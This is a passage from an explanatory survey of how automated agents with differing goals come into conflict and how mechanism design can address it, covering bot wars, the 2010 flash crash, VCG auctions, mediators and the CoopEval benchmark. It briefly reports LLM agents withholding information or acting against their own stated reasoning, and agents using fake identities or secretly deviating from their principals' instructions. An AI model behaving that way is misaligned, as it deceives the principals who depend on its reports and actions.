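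The replication also has weaknesses. It sorts reverts mainly by the short comments that bots leave with their edits, which describe what a developer meant the bot to do. CyberBot II, for example, labeled its edits as rescuing sources while it was deleting them. Geiger and Halfaker checked random samples of edits to reduce such errors. Their data also include the mass removal of links in 2013, which the original study didn't cover, so the share of routine work may have been lower in the earlier period. Both had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, although they published their data and code for others to check. The individual cases still show that a count of reverts is a poor measure of conflict.

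### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares suddenly fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to end the day down 348. The US futures market regulator (CFTC) and stock market regulator (SEC) produced the official findings, which appeared that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

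The crash began in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. A mutual fund company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the value of its shares, so it set a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9 percent of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price and however fast this meant selling. The events in the afternoon were:

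| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling in an already nervous market |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of the contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and the price falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilises and starts to recover |
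| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling while prices are rising |

High-frequency traders use fast programs to buy and sell within moments, and they try to hold little at any time. When they passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose although few new buyers had arrived. The selling program sold faster in response. Its target was 9 percent of trading volume, so for 27,000 contracts traded it would sell about 2,400 more, twelve times as many as the high-frequency traders had added to their holdings.

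The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically after large price moves, and some firms withdrew from the market completely. With few real offers left, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

The selling program can't explain the whole crash. It sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling. Investors selling for longer-term reasons, including the fund, sold a net total of more than 80,000 in that time, so the program accounted for less than half. It then sold the remaining 40,000 or so after the pause without stopping the recovery. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account had not convinced everyone in the industry. In 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of manipulating the E-Mini market, including on the day of the crash, with large orders that Sarao meant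 to cancel. The following year, Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

The traders had different goals, as buyers and sellers do, but they didn't all lose. Anyone who bought near the bottom and held for a few minutes made a profit. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those before the crash, but let less extreme trades stand.

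Like the pricing programs, the selling program served its own user badly. The fund had made an earlier sale of similar size by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

The withdrawal of trading firms looks more like a social dilemma. A firm that stops trading protects itself from prices it doesn't understand, but leaves fewer buyers and sellers for everyone else. One withdrawal makes little difference, but many at once can leave a market with almost no buyers. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that prices fell further when some high-frequency firms pulled out. It is unknown whether those firms would have done better if all of them had stayed.

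### Job applications written with AI

A tailored cover letter used to take time to write, so employers could treat it as a sign of an applicant's interest and ability. Language models let applicants write one quickly. Each applicant has a reason to send one, but once most do, employers learn little from the letters.

Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied this loss of information in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), using data from Freelancer.com, a website where workers apply for short jobs. Employers were willing to pay more for workers whose applications closely matched the job until language models became widely available. Using a model of the market, Galdin and Silbert estimated that if written applications revealed nothing about ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

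In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye studied the launch of an AI cover-letter tool on an online job platform. Access to the tool raised an applicant's chance of hearing back from an employer, so the outcome was not bad for everyone, though applicants with access to AI can gain at the expense of those without it. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 51 percent. Employers started to rely more on other evidence, such as past work, which should limit the damage.

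Employers and applicants already had different goals before language models existed, since even weak applicants want to look strong. Language models made the letters easier to write. In the room with two controllers, making it easier for each side to act increased the waste because each side did more. Here, easier writing saves applicants time, and the main loss is information about ability. Employers can use AI to screen more applications than people could read, but no screening system can recover information that the letters no longer contain.

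### A third of failures?

Records of AI agents working in teams could provide broader evidence than individual cases. VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026) misdescribes a Berkeley study, which it says attributed roughly a third of agent failures to misaligned goals. The article is a sponsored piece for Outshift, a Cisco unit that sells ideas and tools for coordinating agents.

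*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on records from seven software frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. With help from human experts, the researchers identified 14 types of failure, which fall into three categories: poor specification of the system, inter-agent misalignment, and poor checking of results. Inter-agent misalignment made up about 32 percent of failures.

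But Cemri and colleagues define inter-agent misalignment as a breakdown in the flow of information and in coordination. It has six types:

- restarting a conversation for no reason
- failing to ask for clarification
- drifting away from the task
- withholding information
- ignoring another agent's input
- acting in a way that doesn't match one's own reasoning

The last type is the most common, at about 13 percent of all failures, and it can occur with only one agent. Withholding information, the type that most resembles a conflict of goals, accounts for less than 1 percent. An appendix adds "conflicting behaviors" to the description of the category, but agents with the same goal can also behave in conflicting ways.

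The records also come from benchmark tasks that the researchers ran on open-source software, so they don't show how often deployed agents fail. In each run, the whole team worked on the same task, which means conflicts between different users' goals could not appear.

Some researchers have read the category much as VentureBeat did. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists "conflicting objectives" as part of it. *ToMAS* (2026) is closer to the original, describing agents that fail to track one another's roles, knowledge or intentions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team of forecasting agents that would have done better with more disagreement, because pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

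The main result in a VentureBeat article comes from debates that Outshift staged between teams of five agents. In 75 percent of them, all five agreed on a wrong outcome. In another example, a sales agent tells engineering agents that a customer needs a product for 100,000 users. They build it for 100,000 users in total, but the customer meant 100,000 at the same time. Outshift's head, Vijoy Pandey, treats this as a failure to align goals, although everyone involved wanted to give the customer the right product.

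Pandey's best example of goal mismatch is a company whose sales, legal and finance agents each pursue their own department's targets until a deal stalls. This could well happen, but the article gives no figures for how often it does. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, expect failures from misaligned incentives to emerge mainly when several organisations' agents share an environment, because an organisation can change its own agents' instructions but not those of another organisation's agents. Records from shared environments would therefore be more informative than those Cemri and colleagues collected.

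### Limits of case evidence

The book on flies became famous because its price was absurd. Nobody counted the pairs of pricing programs that settled on ordinary prices, so we can't use the case to estimate how often such programs fail. Wikipedia is unusual because it keeps a complete public record. Between 0.5 and 1 percent of bots' edits to articles reverted another bot. If 0.5 percent of those reverts were part of a real conflict, then one in every 20,000 to 40,000 bot edits to articles was. The rate could be much higher on platforms that don't vet bots before they start work.

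The known cases can also leave out losses that are small or hard to notice. Nobody noticed for more than two years that Mathbot and FrescoBot were undoing each other's edits, and a slightly worse match between workers and jobs doesn't make the news. Companies may also keep the most relevant records private. Anthropic, for example, had seen behaviour in real use like that in its backend experiment, but the detailed figures come from the experiment.

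Even a complete record of what programs did may not reveal what their owners wanted. Two bot developers might disagree about whether an image belongs in a Wikipedia article, or agree that it doesn't but use different rules for removing it. One might also be angry with the other. Geiger and Halfaker point out that all three situations would produce the same pattern of reverts. The researchers could often tell these situations apart because Wikipedia's developers explain and defend their bots in public. There is no comparable record for the two booksellers or for most of the traders in the flash crash.

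Cases also rarely include a comparison group. To show that differing goals caused a loss, we would need to know what similar agents would have done with a shared goal. The fight between CyberBot II and AnomieBOT comes closest to a natural test of a different cause, the bug, because the fight ended when a developer fixed it and nobody's goals had changed. The fund's slower sale before the flash crash is a weaker comparison, because the market was already under stress on 6 May.

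Collections of failures have the same problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies how communication between agents breaks down, but it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. If these breakdowns are just as common in discussions that reach the right answer, they may not cause the failures.

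## Mechanism design: rules that make differing goals compatible

An operator can rarely make agents with different principals want the same thing, so mechanism design changes the rules rather than the agents' goals. A mechanism is a set of rules, such as payments, votes or contracts, under which agents pursuing their own goals reach a good outcome for the group. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes the field as game theory in reverse. Game theorists usually start from the rules and predict what agents will do, while a mechanism designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that lead to it.

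### Charging for externalities

In the room with two controllers, each controller ignores what its effort does to the other. A designer can correct this by charging each one for the amount by which its effort raises the other's loss. The first controller's charge is

(T − 18)² − (20 + u2 − 18)²,

where the last term is the second controller's loss from the temperature if the first were off. That term doesn't depend on u1, so the first controller now does best by minimising

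(T − 22)² + (T − 18)² + c·u1².

The second controller minimises the same expression with u2 in place of u1. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

2(u1 + u2) + c·u1 = 0

2(u1 + u2) + c·u2 = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that u1 = u2, and then both must be zero. Both controllers switch off, and each loses 4 instead of 44. Neither pays anything, because neither affects the other. With c = 0.1, heating by 1.8 degrees would still cut the first controller's own loss from 4 to 0.36, but the controller would now pay more than 10 in charges.

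Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after the economist who described the narrow and wide roads. A toll worth 30 minutes on the narrow road would split the drivers evenly between the two. But each driver's travel time and toll would still add up to the equivalent of 60 minutes, so the drivers gain only if the toll money comes back to them.

To set the charge, the designer must know the other agent's loss. Suppose the second controller can't heat or cool and only reports its target to the designer. If its target is 18 but it reports 16, the formula rewards the first controller for cooling the room by about a degree, and the second's true loss falls from 4 to 1.1. The designer therefore needs rules that also make honest reports worthwhile.

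### Making honesty the best policy

Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, explains the problem using the sale of a single item. If the item is free, everyone exaggerates how much they want it. If the winner pays their own bid, everyone bids less than the item is worth to them. In William Vickrey's 1961 solution, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid then determines whether they win, but not the price. Someone who values the item at 10 wants to win at any price below 10 and lose at any price above it, and a bid of 10 achieves that.

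The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to other group decisions. Each agent reports what every option is worth to it, and the mechanism picks the option with the highest total. Each agent then pays the amount by which its presence leaves the others worse off. Suppose three agents must choose between A and B:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 10 | 0 | 9 |
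| **Agent 2** | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent 3** | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The mechanism picks A, by 10 to 9. Without agent 1 it would have picked B, which is worth 9 to the others, so agent 1 pays 9 and has a net gain of 1. Agents 2 and 3 pay nothing, because A would have won without either of them.

No agent can gain by lying. Agent 1 would pay 9 if it claimed any value above 9, and a lower claim would make B win and leave it with nothing. Agent 2 could make B win by claiming more than 7, but it would then pay 7 for something worth 6. Agent 3 would have to claim more than 4 to make B win, and it would then pay 4 for something worth 3.

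The chapter *Mechanism Design*, from a dissertation by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, gives the general proof. After paying, an agent is left with

its own value of the chosen option + the others' reported value of it − the total the others would have had without the agent.

The agent's report can't change the last term, so the agent wants the mechanism to maximise the sum of the first two. The mechanism does this when the agent reports honestly.

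The proof covers only agents that act alone. If agents 2 and 3 each claimed that B was worth 11, B would win by 22 to 10. B would also have won with just one of them, so neither would pay anything.

### Where the money goes

The three agents get 10 units of value from A, but agent 1 pays 9 of them to the mechanism. If that money can't go back to the agents, they keep only 1 unit in total. A simple majority vote would have chosen B and left them with 9 units.

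Sharing the payment would give agents a reason to overstate their values. If agents 2 and 3 split whatever agent 1 paid, agent 2 could claim 6.9 instead of 6. A would still win, by 10 to 9.9, but agent 1 would pay 9.9 and agent 2's share would rise.

*Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) shows that when agents may have any preferences, only VCG and its close relatives always pick the best option and always make honesty the best policy. The relatives differ from VCG only by payment amounts that an agent's own report can't affect. None of these mechanisms can guarantee that the payments always sum to zero.

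A designer can sometimes return part of the money to the agents. Ruggiero Cavallo's method gives each agent a share of the least revenue the mechanism could have collected, whatever that agent reported. Suppose three agents value a single item at 10, 8 and 6. The winner pays 8, and each agent gets back a third of the second-highest bid among the other two, which comes to 2, 2 and 2.67. Together, the agents keep 8.67 of the 10 units of value. In the choice between A and B, the method returns nothing, because each of the three agents could have reduced the revenue to zero by reporting different values.

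Payments can balance if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average for an agent that has correct beliefs about the others and expects them to be honest. But some agents may then expect to do worse than if they stayed out.

### Voting and bargaining have limits too

Without payments, honest reporting is harder to achieve. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to votes with at least three possible outcomes, when every outcome can win and voters may rank them in any order. If no voter can ever gain by lying, one voter must be a dictator, whose favourite always wins. Under any other rule that meets these conditions, a voter can sometimes gain by voting tactically, such as by choosing a second choice because the first has no chance.

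The theorem still allows rules that give people no reason to lie when preferences have a simpler structure. Suppose three people want a room at 18, 21 and 22 degrees, and each is less happy the further the temperature is from their target. If the room is set to the middle one of the three targets they report, nobody gains by lying. The person who wants 18 degrees can claim 10 and the result is still 21, while a claim above 21 could only make the room warmer. Nobody gains by lying in a majority vote between two options either.

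Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, found a limit that holds even with payments. A seller has one item, a buyer may want it, and each knows only what it is worth to them. Their values are independent and could lie anywhere in two overlapping ranges. No bargaining procedure can then meet all of these conditions in equilibrium:

- they trade whenever the buyer values the item more
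- no outside money comes in
- neither side expects to lose by taking part

The proof covers every procedure, because a designer can turn any equilibrium of any bargaining game into a mechanism that gives the same results when traders report their values honestly. The designer asks the traders for their true values and makes the moves they would have made.

When both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gains from trade are:

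| Rule | Average gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever the buyer values the item more | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best feasible rule | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |

Full efficiency would require an outside subsidy of at least 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade. Without one, the best feasible rule lets the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

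The buyer and seller can reach that result by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. (Erdogan and colleagues used the same pricing rule in their auction.) A seller who values the item at 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 bids about 0.48. They don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.5. Private information prevents the trade, as it can prevent a peaceful settlement in Fearon's account of war.

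The loss need not be large. Kang and Vondrák (2019) proved in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* that if the buyer's and seller's values come from the same distribution, a fixed price equal to the average value captures at least half the possible gains. Neither side can benefit from misreporting its value, whatever it believes about the other.

### Contracts and promises

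Agents can also change their own incentives by making binding agreements. Suppose two prisoners can sign a contract that fines either of them 2 for confessing. If both sign, confessing while the other stays silent yields 4 − 2 = 2, compared with 3 for silence. Confessing when the other confesses yields 0, compared with 1 for silence. Both therefore stay silent, and nobody pays the fine. Signing is safe because the contract takes effect only if both sign.

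*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats legal contracts as conditional commitments of this kind. But a commitment that helps the agents can hurt others. If every seller in a market promises to match its competitors' prices, each may do best by charging the monopoly price.

A promise of payment can also help agents coordinate without costing anything. In an example from Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, two companies choose how their agents will communicate, in ordinary language or in a structured format. Company 1 prefers language and company 2 prefers the structured format:

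| | Company 2: language | Company 2: structured |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1: language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **Company 1: structured** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

A platform promises company 1 an extra 6 if it chooses language and company 2 doesn't. Language is now better for company 1 whatever company 2 does, so company 2 chooses it too, and the platform never has to pay. This outcome favours company 1. The platform could instead toss a coin to pick a format and recommend it to both companies. Each would then average 4, and neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation.

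A platform can also ban a harmful option, which can raise the total payoff without making everyone better off. In another of their examples, two companies choose the models that will bargain for them, and company 2 can add a tool for looking up market prices. Both pick cheap models, company 2 adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Both would have done better with better models and no tool, getting 3.91 and 4.23. Banning the tool raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, but company 2's payoff falls to 3.85 because both companies still choose cheap models.

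### Handing the choice to a mediator

A mediator in this theory is a reliable third party that offers to act for the agents. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) stress that agents remain free to refuse and act for themselves.

Take the prisoner's dilemma again, with a mediator that follows a published rule. If both prisoners delegate, it keeps both silent. If only one delegates, it confesses on that prisoner's behalf. The payoffs are:

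| | B delegates | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **A stays silent** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A confesses** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating is never worse for A than confessing, and it is better if B delegates. The same is true for B, so both have good reason to delegate and get 3 each. The rule requires no payments and doesn't change the prisoners' preferences. Both confessing is still an equilibrium, but neither prisoner would lose anything by delegating instead. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, includes a mediator with this rule.

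Delegation has to be genuine, so *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes that an agent can't pretend to hand over its choice and then act for itself. A prisoner who could do that would get a payoff of 4 by confessing while the mediator kept the other prisoner silent.

Larger groups face a harder trade-off. Suppose the ten herders have a mediator that keeps each herder at one cow if all ten delegate, and otherwise adds a second cow for each herder who delegated. If one herder refuses, all ten get 5 instead of 10, including the nine who delegated.

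*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a gentler mediator that changes agents' actions only if this leaves no delegating agent worse off. If one herder refused to delegate, the mediator could still hold the other nine to one cow each, which would give each of them 9 instead of 5. But the herder who refused would get 14, so each herder would again be tempted to stay out.

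### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can make commitments that people can't, because others can read their code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. If both submit the same program, which cooperates when the two programs are identical and defects otherwise, they both cooperate. A player who submits a different program instead faces defection and gets a payoff of at most 2, rather than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, without repetition or an outside enforcer.

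Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. This result resembles the folk theorems for repeated games and leaves the same problem of choosing among many equilibria. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection is still one of them.

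Requiring identical code is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program would make the other defect, even though a comment doesn't affect what a program does. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce identical code.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that look for mathematical proofs about how the other program will behave. Programs with different code can cooperate this way, and none of them cooperates with a program that defects against it.

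*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a simpler approach. A program cooperates with a small probability, such as 10 percent. Otherwise it simulates the other program and cooperates only if the simulated program does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after ten runs on average, and both cooperate. A program that always defected against this one would get an average payoff of 2.2, instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. With three players, each run may have to simulate two others, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

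### Safe Pareto improvements

Suppose two principals send agents into a dispute and can't predict how it will end. Each agent can yield or insist:

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A insists** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

This game, known as Chicken, has two equilibria in which one agent insists and the other yields. In a third, each agent insists with probability 1/12 and has an average payoff of 2.83.

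The principals could try to make a clash less damaging, so that each side loses 1 instead of 10. But agents that knew this would have less reason to yield. In the equilibrium with random choices, each would insist a third of the time, and the average payoff would fall to 2.33.

Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld developed a way around this problem called a safe Pareto improvement. The principals would reduce the damage from a clash but instruct their agents to act as though it were still 10. The agents would clash as often as before, with less harm each time, and the average would rise to 2.90. The principals don't need to know which equilibrium the agents will play, because neither principal can end up worse off in any of them.

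The argument assumes that agents treat two games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally. Each principal must also trust the other's instructions, since an agent that secretly used the true cost would insist more often. The paper proposes commitments that others can verify afterwards.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses programs that first work out what they would have done by default. If the result would be wasteful, they switch to an outcome that is better for both sides. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) suggests using the same reasoning to compare mechanisms that have several equilibria. These methods can reduce the harm when the two sides fail to agree on who should give way, though they don't resolve that disagreement.

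### How well AI agents fit the theory

The theory assumes that agents understand the rules and believe the operator will follow them. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of 60 years of work, the field's recent concerns include participants with limited reasoning and designers with limited power to commit. Both concerns matter for language models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that some models were more honest than others in a VCG auction, although honesty is the best strategy under its rules.

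Simpler rules may help. In an auction with a rising price, a bidder only has to decide whether the item is still worth the current price. Software can also make commitments easier to check, because an operator can publish a mechanism's code. Reading a language-model agent's code reveals less, since most of the agent's behaviour comes from learned parameters that are hard to interpret.

Charges and fines need someone who can collect them. Madmon and Tennenholtz think this is realistic on platforms that already bill for each request or token, but not in open-source or decentralised systems with no central authority. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements automatically) and the power to expel agents that break the rules.

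Another proposal is to give every user the same amount of virtual currency, so that richer users can't outbid the rest for shared resources. More capable agents might still bid more effectively. The VCG proof also assumes that a unit of currency is worth the same to an agent whichever option wins, which may not be true if the agent can spend it only on later requests.

An agent's goals also have to stay fixed while it reports them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) argues that standard truthful auctions fail for language models whose valuations depend on the wording of the prompt. If a rephrased prompt lowered agent 1's value for A from 10 to 8, the VCG mechanism would pick B, even though agent 1 had reported honestly. Anyone who could influence the wording could therefore influence the decision.

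Finally, the operator has to know which accounts belong to the same agent. If agent 2 could open a second account, it could claim that B was worth 8 to each account. B would win by 19 to 10, and agent 2 would pay nothing, because B would still have won with either one of the accounts removed. Tomašev and colleagues call the use of fake identities to claim extra resources a Sybil attack. They suggest persistent digital identities for agents and, for some allocations, proof that each account belongs to a different person.

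A copy of an agent may be a real participant. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney, 2026) simulated a market in which 16 providers each had their planning software copied. Under one set of rules, each copy became a new supplier. Under another, the original owner licensed the copy and no new participant appeared. Under a third, the copy became a successor that shared the original's obligations but not its balance. The agents did the same work in all three versions, but the rules changed who owned the copies, who owed the work and who was paid.

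Every task in the simulation succeeded, so it never mattered whether copies inherited obligations or counted as new suppliers. If a provider failed to deliver, an owner could let the original default and keep trading through a copy that counted as a new supplier. A copy that inherited obligations would still owe the work.

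## Tests of rule changes

### Talk and fines on a shared resource

*Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992) is the classic test of whether new rules can stop the members of a group from all losing together. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight people play an investment game that modeled a shared resource. In each round, players split their tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents per token, and a shared one. If the group put X tokens into the shared investment, each of those tokens paid 23 − X/4 cents.

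If the group puts in X tokens in total, its gain over the safe investment is 18X − X²/4 cents. The gain is highest at 36 tokens, when it is $3.24. But each extra token lowers the return on everyone else's tokens, and a selfish player ignores that. In equilibrium each player puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the gain drops to $1.28, about 40 percent of the maximum.

With 25 tokens per player, groups achieved these shares of the possible gain:

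| Rules | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking and no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, in groups that then chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Without talk or fines, people did even worse than the equilibrium. Fines alone led them to hold back a little, but fining one another cost more than they gained by holding back. Talk worked much better, even though promises to hold back were not binding. The last row may overstate the benefit of combining talk and fines, because groups that chose to have fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

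### Agents that learn to share their losses

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, tested a rule for learning algorithms under which agents take on part of one another's losses. To show why such a rule might be necessary, they give a game in which agent 1 chooses x1 and agent 2 chooses x2, both between 0 and 1:

L1 = x1² + 1/(x2² + k)

L2 = x2² + 1/(x1² + k)

Choosing a higher number increases an agent's own loss and reduces the other agent's. Each agent therefore does best by choosing 0, whatever the other does. Both choosing 0 is the only equilibrium, and in it each agent loses 1/k, which is 10 when k = 0.1. If both chose 1, each would lose only about 1.9.

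Learning that anticipates other learners doesn't help. LOLA, the method that cut losses in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, steers how the other agent learns. In this game, agent 2 follows the slope 2·x2 whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 can't steer agent 2's learning. Gemp and colleagues conclude that the game causes the problem rather than the learning.

D3C changes the game while the agents learn:

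1. Each agent divides its own loss into shares that add up to 1. At first it keeps 99 percent and assigns the rest to the other agents.
2. Each agent trains on a new loss, made up of the share of its own loss that it kept and the shares that others assigned to it. The total loss stays the same, because the agents only redistribute it.
3. While an agent's new loss is falling, it leaves its shares alone. If the loss rises, it changes them.
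4. An optional penalty pulls each agent back towards keeping all of its own loss.

The third step is based on the price of anarchy, a ratio that nobody can compute for a large game. Each agent instead estimates an upper bound on it for the small region between its current choices and its next ones. The bound uses Roughgarden's smoothness argument and increases when the agent's loss is rising. An agent that cannot calculate slopes tries a random change to its shares for a while. If its loss rises during the trial, it moves the shares in the opposite direction.

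In the two-variable game, selfish learners get a clear warning. If both move from 0.95 down to 0.5 on their way to the equilibrium, each one's loss rises from 1.9 to 3.1. A little sharing is then enough to remove most of the damage. With k = 0.1, two agents that each give the other's loss the weight shown here would settle at these choices:

| Weight on the other's loss | Choice of each agent | True loss of each agent |
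|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 1.9 |

### D3C on larger problems

Gemp and colleagues compared D3C with selfish learners in five larger games. One was a version of Braess's traffic network with four drivers. Selfish learners all took the shortcut, which made every journey longer. D3C learners' average journey time was close to the best possible. D3C learners also had shorter average journeys than selfish learners across 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox.

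In a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, selfish learners always reached an equilibrium where the total loss was 10/9 of the minimum, while D3C learners reached the minimum. The possible improvement was small, only a tenth of the selfish learners' total loss. In another game, a predator chased two agents around a table, and the agent it caught up with could escape only if the other moved out of the way. The agents learned to move out of the way by giving more weight to each other's reward than to their own.

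In the coin game, where LOLA learners had mostly collected coins of their own colour, D3C came close to the results of agents trained from the start to maximise the total reward, but it was less stable. In one run, the agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a time and then cooperated again. Such swings occurred under various settings of the method.

In the last game, Cleanup, five players could eat apples or clean the river that the apples depend on. D3C raised both the total and the individual rewards over selfish learning. Agents trained directly on the total reward always split into three that ate apples and two that cleaned and got nothing. With D3C, the agents took turns, and all five earned something.

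These results show that selfish goals caused much of the loss, since changing what the agents minimised removed it. Agents with different principals might not accept the change, because an agent under D3C decides who shares its own loss but not whose losses it receives. Suppose agent 2 in the two-variable game assigns half its loss to agent 1, which assigns nothing in return. Agent 1 then works to reduce agent 2's loss, but agent 2 has no reason to reduce agent 1's. Agent 1's true loss is 10.6, worse than with no sharing, and agent 2's is 1.4.

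Agents must also report their rewards to one another, and a dishonest agent could exaggerate its losses to attract help. Gemp and colleagues guarantee only that the total loss is preserved, and they rely on experiments to show that joining is worthwhile. D3C therefore best suits agents that one operator controls. OpenAI used a simpler version of the idea to train a team of agents to play the video game Dota 2, raising the weight on teammates' rewards by hand during training.

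### Contracts between learning agents

Separate owners might accept a contract more readily, because an agent can refuse to sign it. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let learning agents agree to binding transfers of reward before playing. For example, an agent that polluted a river could owe part of its reward to the others.

Contracts of this type can rule out every equilibrium in which the agents' total payoff is less than optimal, according to later work by Haupt and co-authors. But they can divide the gains very unevenly. Suppose two agents get 1 each if both defect and 2 each if both cooperate. One could propose a contract that penalizes defection enough to deter it and transfers 0.9 to the proposer when both cooperate. The other agent should sign, because it would get 1.1 instead of 1, but the proposer would get 2.9.

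When agents promise each other payments, consent from both sides matters. Suppose agent 1 can either earn 1 for itself or do a job that earns it nothing and gives agent 2 a payoff of 10. If agent 2 promises 5 for the job and agent 1 does it, both end up with 5. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that such one-sided promises are not enough to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers have since studied payments that build up in small steps and contracts that take effect only if every player accepts them. In 2023 and 2024, two groups tried contracts with language models, but neither compared them with a wide range of other rules.

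### Four rules, four games and six models

*CoopEval*, a benchmark that Emanuel Tewolde and co-authors released in 2026, made that comparison. It tests four kinds of rule in four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.
- **Public goods.** Three players each decide whether to contribute 1 to a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally, so each player gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do.
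- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2.
- **Trust.** One player decides whether to entrust another $4 to a partner who already holds $1. The partner's business quadruples the money, and the partner either shares the result equally or keeps it. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.

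Without extra rules, selfish players who reason correctly will defect in all four games. Each rule gives them a reason not to. Under *repetition*, the same players have an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round and can see the last three rounds. Under *reputation*, they meet new partners each round but can see what those partners did before. A fuller version also shows how the partners' earlier partners had behaved. With a *mediator*, players can let a program that follows a published plan choose for them. With a *contract*, they agree on payments that depend on what each player does.

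The models, not researchers, wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts. Each model proposed one, the models in the game voted on the proposals, and each could then refuse the winning proposal. A mediator acted only for the models that delegated to it, and a contract needed the consent of every model in the game.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model received prompts to maximise its own points, with neutral labels for the actions. Every combination of models played every game three times under each rule except reputation, where partners changed at random. Each model made more than 8,000 decisions.

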